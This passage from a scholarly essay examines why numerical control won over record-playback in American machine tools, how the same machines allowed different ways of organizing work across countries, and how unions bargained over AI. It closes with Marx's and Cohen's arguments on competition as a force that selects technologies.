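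However, the inventors of record-playback also wanted to save on skilled labor. They expected a few excellent machinists to make the tapes and unskilled people to load and unload the machines. One manager at General Electric called the system a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists." Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist for the company, based *Player Piano*, his novel about the human cost of automation, on record-playback. So the choice between the two systems was about the form of automation, and many machinists would have had reason to fear either one.

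### General Electric after the 1946 strike

In January 1946, workers closed all of General Electric's American plants in a strike over pay. In Schenectady, New York, 15,000 members of the local electrical workers' union turned out. Machinists had helped to found the union and still led it, and local clergymen and businessmen supported the strikers. The company settled in March with a raise of 18.5 cents an hour. Lemuel Boulware, a vice president, reportedly told other managers that the employees had come to believe they were in control, and that this fantasy had to be eradicated. General Electric then took a harder line in wage talks, campaigned against the union's communist leadership, and pushed employees to work faster.

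Later that year, two of the company's young engineers at Schenectady, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, began work on record-playback. By 1947 they had a lathe that could repeat a machinist's movements to within a thousandth of an inch, as accurately as any template-following machine on the market. The engineers did all the machining for the recordings themselves, although the company employed some of the most skilled machinists in the world. Holmes recalled that nobody told the union about the project.

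The people who came to see the lathe did not want to buy it. Some thought its 200 or so electronic tubes were too complicated for a machine shop. Others pointed out that if a part needed a template for the recording, they might as well use the template to make all the copies. The system also reproduced any errors in the template. Holmes and his colleagues had ideas for addressing several of the complaints but no money left to develop them. In any case, General Electric sold its controls only to the companies that built machine tools, and those companies were reluctant to make their existing designs obsolete.

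Some visitors also disliked how much control the system left to machinists. An engineer from a leading machine-tool company said he wanted to tell the machine, "Do what I say, not what I do." He meant partly that a recording could never be better than the person who made it, but according to Noble, he also meant that the machine should do what managers wanted and not what workers did. Bethlehem Steel had already complained to General Electric that its operators were deciding among themselves how many steel rolls to finish each day, and had asked for an automatic grinder to stop this. Earl Troup, who worked in the group handling industrial uses, recalled that numerical control gave managers control of the machine, and asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?"

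General Electric stopped promoting record-playback after it received a large order for numerical control equipment. One of its later control systems could still record a machinist's movements, but the company removed the instructions for doing so from the manual.

### The Air Force as customer

Numerical control began with John Parsons, a manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades in Michigan. He was using a computer to calculate points along the curve of a blade, and thought the same figures could control the cutting machine directly. In 1949 he persuaded the Air Force to pay for the idea, and gave most of the research to a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that had worked on gun controls. MIT publicly demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952, by which time Parsons had lost his place in the project.

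Thomas Edwards, the engineer who supervised the work for the Air Force, already doubted it. In 1951 he argued that recording movements would probably be a much cheaper way to control machine tools, since it needed no high-speed computer. Lockheed wanted a machine to cut large sections of aircraft skin, and Edwards recommended a bid from the toolbuilder Giddings and Lewis, which planned to use record-playback. Giddings and Lewis won the contract but switched to numerical tapes before regular production began. Edwards's superior, Joseph Columbro, recalled that Edwards had convinced him, but that more senior officers thought they had already invested too much in numerical control to try something else.

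Manufacturers were not keen on numerical control until the Air Force created a market for it. In 1955, when hardly any numerically controlled machines existed, the Air Force switched a large order from template-following machines to these. It bought 105 machines or conversions, installed them in its contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn to use them. By Noble's count, the military spent at least $62 million developing and spreading the technology between 1949 and 1959.

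The Air Force also paid MIT to write a programming language called APT (Automatically Programmed Tools). It could control a cutter along five axes at once, moving it in three directions while tilting it, which was useful for making wings. But APT needed the largest computers available, and at first all its programmers were professional mathematicians. The aircraft industry made it the standard language, and government contracts began to require it. An Army study in 1974 found that programming the same parts in a simpler language, NUFORM, took between a third and a half as long. The owner of the company that produced NUFORM said he had lost government contracts because he did not use APT, even when he bid less than his rivals.

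Few small shops could afford numerically controlled machines. In 1973, shops with fewer than 100 employees made up 83 percent of the metalworking industry but owned only 22 percent of these machines. Besides buying the machine, a shop needed programmers, access to a computer and people who could repair electronics. The federal government offered small firms loans for up to 85 percent of the purchase price, but made only 66 loans in three years. According to a supervisor at Ford, one company in Buffalo bought a numerically controlled milling machine at Ford's urging, had to wait for Ford to supply the tapes, and went bankrupt.

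### Two explanations and one inference

Noble gives two explanations for these events and keeps them fairly separate in the essay. The first concerns relations between firms, and between firms and the military. The Air Force wanted extremely complex parts and did not much mind what they cost, so toolbuilders designed machines for it that were too expensive and complicated for everyone else. The second concerns relations between managers and workers. Managers had been trying for decades to stop machinists from limiting their output, and numerical control offered a way to move decisions about speed and method into the office.

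The military's role explains the cost of numerical control. Noble uses managers' motives to explain why record-playback was rejected, but he admits they were not the only reason. He also mentions the Air Force's technical requirements, its subsidies, and the hope that numerical control would save more money on templates and on the fixtures that hold parts in place. He says he emphasizes the conflict with workers mainly because other histories leave it out.

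His argument about managers has three premises:

1. A workable alternative to numerical control existed.
2. Numerical control did not beat the alternative on cost.
3. Managers' wish for control over production explains why they chose numerical control anyway.

Noble argues by elimination. If neither technical merit nor cost decided the form of automation, the managers' wish for control seems to be the best remaining explanation. But Noble's own account includes another possible explanation, which is the Air Force's money.

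### Noble's attack on "natural selection"

Noble expected people to say that numerical control must have been the better technology because it survived. He calls this the "Darwinian" view and describes it as a belief in three filters: engineers reject designs that do not work well, business people reject designs that cost too much, and the market ruins business people who choose badly.

Noble does not trust engineers, managers or the market to select the best technology. He argues that engineers consider only a narrow range of designs, because their training, their enthusiasms and their sponsors' specifications rule out the rest. The MIT engineers worked alongside a large digital computer project and were keen to find more uses for digital methods. Managers have to justify new equipment on paper, but they can often get the figures they want, and companies rarely check them afterwards. Government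 auditors reported in 1975 that there was no sure way to predict all the costs of numerical control. And market competition cannot weed out an expensive mistake if the state is paying for it.

Noble adds that new technologies that suit powerful people get time and money to improve, while others have to prove their worth at once. Each new investment in the favored design then makes it less realistic to go back to the alternative.

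This argument is good for the American aircraft industry in the 1950s, because the Air Force bought machines whether or not they saved money, but it is much weaker for firms that have to pay for their own machines. Noble himself reports that toolbuilders in Japan and West Germany focused on commercial customers and made cheaper numerically controlled machines. By 1972, 90 percent of Japanese machines used a simple type of control that an American inventor, Albert Thomas, had promoted at home without success. By 1978 the United States was importing more machine tools than it exported. The extravagant American designs did eventually lose out to competition, but they lost to simpler versions of numerical control, not to record-playback.

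This is awkward for Noble, since record-playback should have had its best chance among customers who cared about cost. He could reply that it came to this contest too late, because other people had spent twenty years improving numerical control while hardly anybody had worked on record-playback. He may be right, but then the outcome abroad cannot tell us which method was better to begin with. (How competition selects technologies in general is a separate question, which one protected market cannot settle.)

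### Could record-playback do the work?

Noble concedes that record-playback could not make the Air Force's most complex parts. A machinist cannot steer a cutter along four or five axes at once, so there would be nothing to record. Giddings and Lewis had hoped to get around this at Lockheed by recording a machine that followed templates, but abandoned the plan before anyone could see how well it worked.

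He replies that such parts were unusual, and estimates that machinists could handle more than 90 percent of metalworking jobs. David Gossard, an engineer who developed an updated version of record-playback in the late 1960s, estimated that 80 percent of numerical work outside the aerospace industry needed full control in only two directions, with limited control in a third. The reply is convincing for ordinary shops, which had little use for five axes.

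But record-playback had not been shown to be a reliable product. The Gisholt Machine Tool Company in Wisconsin, which had hired one of its inventors, built several prototypes and took some orders, but never delivered a machine. Noble answers that numerical control was just as unready. In 1959 the first numerically controlled machines in aircraft factories were out of action about 80 percent of the time, and the Air Force kept paying until they improved. With the same support, record-playback would plausibly have improved too, though we cannot know by how much.

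Record-playback did succeed in industrial robots. Unimation sold its first robot to General Motors in 1961, and workers programmed its robots by guiding the arm through the movements for welding or painting. Unimation's founder recalled managers objecting that workers would use this method to slow the job down. Factories used the robots anyway, because a robot's movements were very hard to describe mathematically. Managers were apparently willing to give up some control when recording was clearly more practical. This suggests that numerical control prevailed in machine tools partly because of its technical advantages, or at least the promise of them.

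### Was it cheaper?

Nobody seems to have run the two systems side by side in production, so the evidence about cost is indirect. Edwards had long experience in metalworking, but he was making a forecast. Eric Leaver, a Canadian engineer who built his own record-playback lathe in 1947, also considered punched tape but rejected it as too expensive and complicated, according to a colleague.

The best figures come from Ford in the late 1960s. Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in the company's tool and die shop in Dearborn, Michigan, spent a few hours teaching two machinists to write simple programs with a calculator. For three typical parts, their programs cost a fifth as much as those from Ford's programming office and took a quarter of the time. Machinists in the shop then programmed all the simpler milling work for a year and a half. When the union insisted that its members keep doing this programming,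 Ford refused, and Kuhn's superiors ordered him to go back to using programs from the programming office.

Noble treats this as proof that managers would pay more to keep control. It is good evidence for that, although it rests on three parts and largely on the recollections of the man whose method lost. But it is not evidence about record-playback, because Kuhn's machinists were writing numerical programs for numerical machines. The test compared two groups of programmers using the same kind of automation.

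In 1972 Kuhn tried something closer to record-playback. He traced a plaster or plastic cast of a car part with a measuring probe and used the movements to produce a numerical tape. He made the tape for a window mechanism in ten minutes, while the usual method could take days. Ford did not adopt this either. Kuhn thought the programming staff were protecting their jobs, and that senior managers did not want to admit they had wasted millions on their own programming language. If so, the fear of losing control to workers was only one of several reasons.

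The second premise is therefore true in a limited sense. Numerical control and record-playback never competed on equal terms, so numerical control did not win on cost. Record-playback may well have been cheaper for simple parts in the 1950s, but probably not for long. The rapid fall in computer prices made it cheaper to calculate a cutter's path, but did much less to reduce the cost of having a skilled machinist make the first part by hand.

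### Control, profit and the military

Managers can want control because it is profitable, and the Ford case does not rule this out. Ford may have expected that a union in charge of programming would eventually cost it more than the cheaper programs had saved. Noble discusses this possibility in a footnote, where he says he thinks it is a mistake to reduce every wish for control to a wish for profit, because doing so removes the distinction between a machine that increases hourly output and one that only weakens workers' resistance. He notes that a gun in the hands of a company's strikebreakers might have the same effect on profits as a better machine.

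The distinction is worth keeping, but it does not show that managers wanted control for its own sake. In a competitive industry, it matters a great deal whether they wanted it for its own sake or for profit. Companies that seek control will tend to beat those that do not if control is profitable, whatever anyone thinks of the result. If it costs more than it brings in, companies that insist on it should lose ground, unless their rivals do the same or a government covers the loss.

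Many of the statements about managers' motives come from engineers and salesmen looking back about thirty years later. Their accounts are fairly consistent, and Noble also quotes enthusiastic remarks from the 1950s about freeing production from the judgment of machinists. Managers surely wanted this, but it is harder to show that their wish was decisive. By Columbro's account, the Air Force overruled Edwards because of the money already spent and MIT's influence. No union was involved, and the officers need not have been thinking about machinists.

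The military explanation is therefore probably enough to explain the development of numerical control. The managers' wish for control helps more to explain why nobody kept record-playback going as a second option for ordinary factories, though an unfinished product, poor marketing and the attraction of the Air Force's money also contributed.

### The small-shop objection

In December 1984, The New York Review of Books printed a letter from B. Kuttner, a numerical control specialist who ran Computer Tool and Die Systems. Kuttner objected that the typical buyer of numerically controlled machines was a small tool and die shop, not a large corporation in conflict with its workers. Tool and die shops make the specialized tools that other factories use, and 90 percent of them had fewer than 50 employees. They bought the machines because they needed a good way to make between 50 and 2,000 copies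 of a part. Kuttner had never seen the switch to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge, and thought that machinists gained skill from it by learning to plan the whole process in advance.

James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book for the magazine, replied that Kuttner was wrong about who owned the machines. In 1983, plants with more than 100 employees had 60 percent of the numerically controlled equipment. But Fallows also thought Noble had exaggerated the loss of skill. He added that Kuttner's description might become more accurate as prices fell and smaller shops bought more machines.

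Together with Noble's figure for 1973, this suggests that the share of numerically controlled machines in smaller plants rose from 22 percent to about 40 percent in ten years. The Air Force was not buying machines for most of these shops. The owner of a shop with eight employees, who may well run a machine himself, has little reason to pay extra for equipment that would help him resist strikes. So the wish to control workers does not explain much of the later spread of numerical control.

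Class conflict could still explain the original choice of numerical control over record-playback. Small shops in 1983 could buy a numerically controlled machine or a conventional one, but hardly anyone was selling record-playback lathes. The shops' purchases show that they preferred numerical control to the alternatives on sale, but not what they would have bought if General Electric and Gisholt had kept developing record-playback.

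### What managers wanted and what they got

Noble warns against assuming that managers got what they wanted, a mistake he says Braverman tended to make. Managers hoped that the length of the tape would determine how long a job took, but cutters wore down, castings varied, and programs contained errors. An operator at Westinghouse described a wrongly programmed machine that moved sideways with the drill still deep in the metal and threw the two-pound drill fifty feet across the shop.

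Because of such problems, most machines had dials that let the operator change the cutting speed. Operators could also use the dials to limit output, and in some shops they routinely ran the machines at 70 or 80 percent of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 percent. Others locked the dials, but then could not get good parts. Several companies that had planned to use cheap, unskilled operators ended up paying more for skilled ones.

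General Electric had similar trouble. Disputes over pay rates for the new machines led to strikes at several of its plants, and its factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, closed for a month in the winter of 1965. By the late 1970s the Lynn factory had newer machines with small built-in computers that let an operator correct a program on the spot. The company did not allow this, and often locked the controls. According to Noble, this led to worse parts and idle machines, because a program that failed on the night shift could not be fixed until the programmers came back in the morning.

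Noble contrasts Lynn with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, of about the same size and with the same types of machines. Operators there routinely rewrote the programs to suit themselves. The local union was unusually strong, had worked with its own computer researchers, and had won a right to take part in decisions about new technology. Noble acknowledges that Kongsberg was exceptional even in Norway, and comparing one pair of factories cannot separate the union's influence from other differences between the countries. But later studies of programmable machines have also found work organized differently around similar equipment.

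Kongsberg supports Noble's view that the conflict between managers and workers affects how people use a machine. It also makes the rejection of record-playback seem less important. If operators could control a numerical machine in Norway, choosing numerical control in the 1950s did not settle who would control the work. Record-playback would not have guaranteed machinists a say either. In 1968 a British trade union consultant, Erik Christenson, found six record-playback machines in use in Britain. The machinists still controlled the work and had kept their old rates of pay, but Christenson doubted that this would last, because most firms wanted to move decisions off the shop floor. Such a firm could have had a few trusted machinists record all its tapes in a separate room.

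## How far the same machine leaves the organization of work open

Lynn and Kongsberg are only two factories, but other researchers have compared larger groups of workplaces that used much the same machine. We can learn from these comparisons what forms automation took, but not whether the owners could have done without the machine, because every workplace had already automated the task.

### The self-acting mule

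Marx named the self-acting mule as the most important of the inventions he described as weapons against the working class. A spinning mule twists cotton into yarn on a long row of spindles, which ride on a carriage that moves out and back. On early mules, a skilled spinner pushed the carriage and wound the yarn by hand. In 1825 the Welsh engineer Richard Roberts patented a mule that did this work automatically. Employers hoped it would let them do without the spinners, who were well paid and well organized.

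In Lancashire, the center of the British industry, the spinners kept their position. A spinner, now called a *minder*, ran a pair of mules with two assistants, the big piecer and the little piecer, who joined broken threads. The minder supervised the piecers and paid them out of the earnings from the mules. *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (Lazonick 1981) reports that employers and piecers both tried to break up this arrangement and failed.

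Lazonick, an economist, compared British and American cotton spinning in the second half of the nineteenth century. In 1891 a mule spinner in Massachusetts earned 32 percent more per hour than a minder in Oldham, near Manchester, and 174 percent more than a big piecer there. By 1897 the gaps were 44 percent and 203 percent. These figures imply that an Oldham minder earned about twice as much as his big piecer, who was often a young man waiting for a pair of mules of his own. The machine did not require such a large pay difference within a crew of three.

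The organization of work also affected workers' incentive to work hard. Lancashire's employers and unions agreed on lists that set the pay for a given amount of yarn. Rates moved up or down by 5 or 10 percent with the state of trade, but the lists stayed in place, so minders could work faster without much fear that their employer would cut the rate in response. American workers had less protection. Lazonick cites evidence from a weaving room in Lowell, Massachusetts, where managers cut piece rates as productivity rose and the weavers learned to hold back. He knew of no detailed study of this behavior in American mule rooms, so this part of his comparison rests largely on other kinds of work.

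Lancashire's employers could still save money by buying cheaper cotton, which broke more often and gave the crew more threads to join. In its report for 1888, the spinners' union said that most disputes had once been about old machinery but were now about "bad work."

Labor relations may even have affected which machine was worth buying. American mills switched much faster than British ones from the mule to the ring frame, which spun continuously and needed less skill. Lazonick recalculated the figures and found that rings saved labor in both countries, but that the saving did little to explain the difference in speed. He thought economists who had explained it by America's larger saving on wages had neglected the cost of cotton. Rings needed better cotton than mules to make the same yarn, so the mule remained attractive wherever employers could get spinners to put up with poor cotton.

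American wages were generally higher and the mills used different materials, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. It shows quite clearly that the mule could be used with more than one way of organizing work, but it is weaker evidence that conflict between workers and employers explains all the differences Lazonick found.

### Who writes the program

Similarly, when factories used computer-controlled machine tools in the 1980s, a machinist could write or change a program at the machine, or a specialist could write it in an office. In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), the management researcher Maryellen Kelley tested statistically which kinds of plant let blue-collar workers take on programming. She used a 1986–87 national survey of production managers at a random sample of American manufacturing plants in 21 industries, drawn to represent plants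 of different sizes.

Small plants that belonged to small firms tended to give workers the most opportunity to program, even after Kelley allowed for technical and economic conditions. Technology and the market for a plant's products therefore did not by themselves determine whether workers programmed the machines. The finding about small plants supports B. Kuttner's claim, in his letter about Noble's book, that machinists in small shops gained skill from numerical control. It also fits Noble's own cases, since General Electric and Ford were among the largest and most complex companies.

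But size can matter for reasons that have little to do with class conflict. A shop with eight employees may not have enough programming to keep a specialist busy, while a company with thousands can have enough for many specialists. The survey also relied on managers' accounts of machinists' jobs, and operators may have done more or less programming than their managers thought.

In *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, Kelley concluded that white-collar and blue-collar workers in American plants often shared control of the machines. Her review of case studies from several countries found no overriding pattern of deskilling and little evidence of general upgrading. She thought the differences had several causes, including labor relations, how a plant had organized work before, and unexpected trouble with the machines. For example, a manager who plans to keep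 operators away from the programs may change his mind after cutters keep breaking for a few weeks.

Permission to edit programs did not necessarily make up for what machinists had lost. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* that running a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than running a conventional one in the firms its researchers visited. The machines also did not reliably weaken unions. In a study of the spread of computerized machine tools in American industry, the economists Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith found that employment gains were strongest for unionized jobs.

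### German and Japanese workshops

The organization of work also differed between countries. In an Aston University thesis, Chiles (1986) found that German firms using numerical control made more use of shop-floor skill than British firms did. One likely reason is that many more German machinists had completed a formal apprenticeship, so German managers took less risk in letting them program the machines.

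Comparisons with Germany are harder to interpret than they seem because the machines were not quite the same. German engineers first followed the American design, but their controls then developed differently until the 1980s, partly because different kinds of companies and research institutes worked on them. If German firms bought controls that were easier to program on the shop floor, some of the difference in organization came from the machines themselves. That would still be evidence that numerical control could take more than one form, but it would not show how much freedom a given machine leaves in organizing work.

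Lazonick (1997), in *Organizational Learning and International Competition*, argues that American manufacturers were unusually determined to take skill off the shop floor, while their Japanese rivals trained operators to set up machines, maintain them and help improve production. Preparing a 1,000-ton press at Toyota for a new part took four hours in 1945 and three minutes by 1971. Mazda cut the setup time for a gear-cutting machine from more than six hours in 1976 to ten minutes in 1980. Operators helped by preparing the next job while the machine was still running the last one, and by suggesting improvements.

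American managers often forbade operators to maintain their own machines because they feared operators would use the opportunity to slow down. The fear may have been reasonable in a plant where managers and workers distrusted each other, but the rule meant a machine could stand idle until somebody else came to fix it.

Japanese managers had less to fear, partly because they had already won a labor conflict. In the late 1940s, militant unions took over idle factories and tried to run them. Companies such as Toyota and Hitachi fired the militants in 1950 and offered the remaining employees a union confined to the company, and more companies did the same after the recession of 1953. Employees got job security until retirement. So although the Japanese system made good use of workers' skill, it was hardly a victory for workers' control. It suggests that the profit from keeping decisions away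 from the shop floor depends on how likely workers are to use those decisions against their employer.

### Did competition correct the American choice?

Cheaper Japanese machines later succeeded, so Noble's case may show only that a government can delay the outcome of market competition.

Competition seems to have made the machines cheaper and simpler, but it took about 25 years. Military money and the caution of buyers explain some of the delay. A factory that buys a machine tool needs spare parts and quick repairs for years afterwards, so it may stay with a familiar supplier even when a foreign machine is much cheaper.

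Competition may also have corrected how companies organized work. If Lazonick is right, American companies lost markets partly because they had refused to develop their operators' skills, and some later recovered by copying their Japanese rivals. He names machine tools among the industries where this happened, but most of his detailed evidence comes from cars and electronics. Japanese toolbuilders also had cheaper designs and more commercial customers, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from how they organized the shop floor.

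Even so, the successful Japanese companies gave operators more responsibility without giving them more power over the company. Competition can push companies to abandon choices that waste money, but it gives them no reason to abandon profitable ones that are bad for workers.

### Rising skill or deskilling

Noble and Braverman both treated the machinist's loss of skill as part of a general tendency of capitalism. Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, argues that Marx may have expected the opposite. In *Capital*, Marx wrote that modern industry keeps changing its methods and moving people between jobs, so it needs workers who can do many kinds of work. Braverman thought Marx meant that only socialism could meet this need. Adler thinks capitalism could partly meet it over a long time, for example through technical schools, even while individual employers destroyed particular skills.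 He suggests that Marx said little about this because bad news is more effective as propaganda.

Adler acknowledges that his reading contains an element of technological determinism and says it agrees with Cohen's. Adler's reading would also help Cohen with the problem of class capacities. If industry makes workers more educated and more used to acting together, growth in the productive forces gives them some of the ability they need to change the relations of production.

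For evidence, Adler compares the occupations of Americans in 1900 and 1970. Farm and other laborers fell from about 30 percent of the workforce to 6 percent, while professional and technical workers rose from 4.3 percent to 14.5 percent. He gave each occupation a fixed score for the skill it required in 1950, and found that the average rose from the equivalent of 10.3 years of schooling to 11.2. Because the scores are fixed, they can show people moving into more skilled occupations but not an occupation becoming less skilled. To address this, Adler reviews other studies, none of which found that individual occupations had lost skill over the long run.

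He also uses a 1967 survey of 2,662 American workers. Among the 170 who had kept the same job for five years while their machines changed, 53 percent said the job now needed more skill and 7 percent said it needed less. But as Adler notes, an employer who has simplified a job may replace the person doing it, who would then not have been among the 170.

Braverman's defenders have a good reply to part of this. The official statistics counted factory machine operators as "semiskilled" and farm laborers as unskilled, so a person who left a farm for an assembly line moved up a grade by definition. Braverman doubted that tending one machine really took more skill than farm work. *Defending Marx and Braverman* also stresses his argument that employers were separating planning from execution in offices as well as factories. If so, the growth of white-collar work is not in itself evidence of rising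 skill. Adler later accepted that how jobs are graded by skill is partly political. In *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production* (2004), he says collective action can produce jobs that need more skill, and can also force managers to give existing jobs a higher grade.

More recent evidence also counts against Adler's optimism about factories. *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (Kunst 2019) finds substantial deskilling since the 1950s, because automation reduced the demand for skilled craftsmen. Earlier research missed this because it treated production workers as a single group. But *The forces of production, lean production and management*, which draws on interviews at American manufacturing firms, reports that managers were generally not preoccupied with control and that many were training workers to do several jobs.

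The two sides' findings can be reconciled. The average skill of a workforce can rise because farm laborers' children become technicians, even if machinists' children find less demand for their parents' trade. Adler is probably right that average skill rose over most of the twentieth century, and the labor-process historians are right that this did little to help the craftsmen.

Adler has a stronger objection to Noble in particular. He says it is easy to show that managers wanted to deskill workers, but Noble does not show that this wish mattered more than the machine's performance. This criticism is fair for machine tools, given how much the Air Force's demand explains.

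Adler's explanation for rising skill now looks weaker. He thought engineers would automate the simplest tasks first and leave people with the difficult ones. In 1990 he could say that intellectual and creative work was well beyond the most advanced technology. AI systems now do some of that work, including writing software and drafting reports, while people still clean most hotel rooms.

### AI and labor conflict

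Some Marxist writers have extended the labor-process argument to AI. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) describes AI as the latest stage in a long struggle between capital's drive to automate, workers' resistance to exploitation and society's search for autonomy. He thinks a theory of automation should explain why automation takes one form rather than another. In his view, theories that start from profit usually explain little about how machines are designed, so he wants to combine them with theories that start from social conflict, the measurement of work and the division of labor.

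Pasquinelli's best example of the division of labor shaping a machine is the origin of mechanical computing. In the 1790s the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony organized the calculation of logarithmic tables by dividing it into simple steps for different people. Charles Babbage later designed his Difference Engine to carry out the same method by machine. Pasquinelli concludes that the division of labor comes first and gives the machine its form, but Adler cites a passage in which Marx says that a machine starts from the tool, not from the worker's labor.

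Machine tools can support either view, since record-playback, unlike numerical control, copied a machinist's work. Language models resemble record-playback in that companies train them on enormous amounts of text that people have written. But the people who wrote the text do not control the model, just as machinists would not necessarily have controlled the tapes of their work. Companies also train language models by trial and error on problems with answers that a computer can check, which is closer to numerical control.

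Pasquinelli also says that automation has historically arrived where workers resist most and labor costs most, although he allows for other factors. These two conditions are hard to separate because strong unions usually raise wages. Programming is a useful test, since American programmers are expensive but few belong to unions. The rapid adoption of AI for programming suggests that high pay and suitable training data are enough to bring automation. Resistance may still affect the form automation takes, which has been the main subject of union bargaining over AI.

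### What unions have bargained for

The best-known agreement ended the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The Writers Guild of America had asked for limits on AI, and the studios at first offered only annual meetings to discuss new technology. After 148 days on strike, the union won a contract that ran until May 2026. Studios could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell them if any material they were given was AI-generated. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed. The contract did not recognize AI as a writer or its output as source material, so a studio could not give a writer an AI draft and pay only the lower rate for a rewrite.

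Most of these terms affect how automation happens, by settling who decides to use the tool and who gets paid for the result. The rule about drafts also affects whether it happens, since it removed one financial reason to replace writers. The union reserved the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts was already prohibited, but it did not win a ban on such training.

American video game performers struck for almost a year over AI and ratified a new agreement in July 2025. The agreement requires companies to get a performer's consent before using a digital copy of their voice or movements, and to disclose how they will use it. During a strike, performers can suspend their consent to new material made with their copies. Marx would have recognized the problem, because a copy that a company can use while the performer is on strike is a very effective weapon against strikes. The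 strike clause doesn't restrict the use of copies at other times.

Contracts have also had some effect after companies introduced AI. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that the news organization Politico had broken its agreement with its journalists' union by introducing AI tools without the required notice and human oversight. The contract allowed AI but gave the journalists a say in how the company brought it into their work.

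These agreements bind only the companies that signed them. A rival with no union contract can use AI more freely, and if its work is good enough and much cheaper, the companies that signed may struggle to keep their promises.

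## When competition selects technologies

A company with a cheaper method puts pressure on its rivals even if it has no hostility toward them or their workers. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx worked through an example of how this pressure spreads a new method through a whole industry. His example may help repair Cohen's theory, which needed a process that favors more productive arrangements even when nobody is aiming at growth. Competition can create a *selection pressure*, a condition in which some variants spread and others decline because of their traits.

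### The employer who doubles his output

In Marx's example, a worker makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Each article uses up six pence of materials and equipment. The worker earns five shillings (60 pence) a day, which is five pence per article. The employer therefore spends 11 pence on each article and sells it for 12, so he makes a shilling a day from each worker.

One employer then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. Materials still cost sixpence per article, but wages now add only 2½ pence, so his cost falls to 8½ pence. He has twice as many articles to sell, so he cuts his price to tenpence to find enough customers. He now makes three shillings a day from each worker.

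Marx does not calculate the effect on the other employers, but it follows from his figures. If they match the new price, they lose a penny on every article, so they have to adopt the new method or leave the trade. Once everyone has adopted it, the price falls to ninepence and profits return to their original level.

| Stage | Price of an article | Daily profit per worker, new method | Daily profit per worker, old method |
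|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the new method | 12 pence | – | 1 shilling |
| One employer has it | 10 pence | 3 shillings | loss of 1 shilling |
| Everyone has it | 9 pence | 1 shilling | loss of 2 shillings |

Marx calls this pressure a "coercive law of competition". The first employer adopts the new method to make more money, and the others follow to avoid ruin. None ends up with a higher profit than before, but none can go back, because the old method would now lose two shillings a day per worker. Marx presented the example in terms of the labor theory of value, which Cohen rejected, but it works just as well with ordinary costs.

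The process can also have results that no employer intended. If workers buy the cheaper goods, employers can eventually pay lower wages. In another of Marx's examples, the cost of keeping a worker falls from five shillings a day to three, and the employer's gain rises from one shilling to three. A shirt manufacturer who installs a faster machine helps to lower the general level of wages, even though he is hardly thinking about it.

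This comes close to the feedback loop that Elster wanted from Cohen. Firms with lower costs can grow by taking business from the others, even if their owners don't know why their costs are lower. But this competitive pressure depends on customers who care about price and firms that have to cover their own losses. It would be much weaker in a cartel, or in an industry like the one Noble studied, where the Air Force paid for the machines.

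### More goods or less work

Marx observed that employers do not raise productivity in order to shorten the working day, even though they could let workers who become twice as productive go home at midday. A worker who learns to make ten times as many articles may still work 12 hours a day, or even 14.

Marx's figures show why Cohen expected competing firms to choose more goods over shorter hours. Suppose the first employer had kept output at 12 articles and cut the working day to six hours at full pay. Each article would still have cost him 11 pence, so his profit would have been unchanged and his workers would have gained six hours of free time. But if just one rival had used the same method to make 24 articles and sold them for 10 pence each, the first employer would have lost a penny on each of his.

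The argument does not require employers to be greedy or workers to prefer goods to leisure. Cohen thought capitalism also influences people's preferences, because companies advertise their products and nobody has much reason to advertise free time.

However, the usual working week in American manufacturing fell from about 60 hours in 1890 to about 40 by the middle of the twentieth century. Some of this reduction came from unions and from laws that applied to many employers at once, so an employer who cut hours did not have to fear that a rival would keep longer ones. Cohen's argument therefore holds for firms acting separately, but it does not show that a whole society must take its productivity gains as more goods rather than shorter hours.

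### Rivalry between societies

Marx's example explains how a method spreads among firms that are already capitalist. Cohen also had to explain why capitalism exists. Chibber (2011) argues in *What Is Living and What Is Dead in the Marxist Theory* that Cohen eventually relied on individuals choosing the relations of production that would save them work. Chibber objects that people rarely get to choose among forms of ownership. And once a form of ownership exists, the people who owe their power to it will defend it, even if another would be more productive.

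Competition between societies might do the selecting instead. Bertram (1990), in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, pointed out that the classic accounts looked for the causes of each transition inside that society, although Marxists knew that technologies and institutions also spread between societies. He proposed that a society whose ownership structure holds back production falls behind its rivals and then has to change or risk defeat.

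In *Analytical Marxism and Historical Materialism* (1993), Carling compared the process to Darwin's theory. Class struggle produces new forms of ownership, much as genetic change produces new kinds of animal, and selection then determines which ones last. Carling called this view *competitive primacy* and thought it might be true. He rejected Cohen's version because it required people to create a whole social structure on purpose.

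As Chibber describes it, Carling's main example starts from Brenner's history of Europe after the Black Death, the plague that killed perhaps a third or more of the population in the fourteenth century. Lords and peasants fought over the terms on which peasants would work the land. In eastern Europe, the lords won and imposed serfdom. In France, the peasants secured lasting rights to their land. In England, the lords were too weak to bring back serfdom but strong enough to keep full ownership of the land, and capitalist farming developed there.

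Carling argued that a breakthrough of this kind was bound to happen eventually. Europe had many separate lordships, and its population repeatedly grew and collapsed, so lords and peasants would keep renegotiating until the English outcome occurred somewhere. Capitalism would then spread through trade and investment, or through war, because a more productive society can pay for a stronger army.

Chibber thinks this example makes the theory look better than it is. Capitalism was so much more productive than earlier systems that it would probably have spread in any case, but earlier class societies differed far less in productivity. War also selects for military strength, which depends on more than productivity. Carling himself admitted that "a large and lumbering empire at a low technical level" might defeat a smaller and more advanced rival. The Mongols, for example, conquered China in the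 thirteenth century with a much less productive economy.

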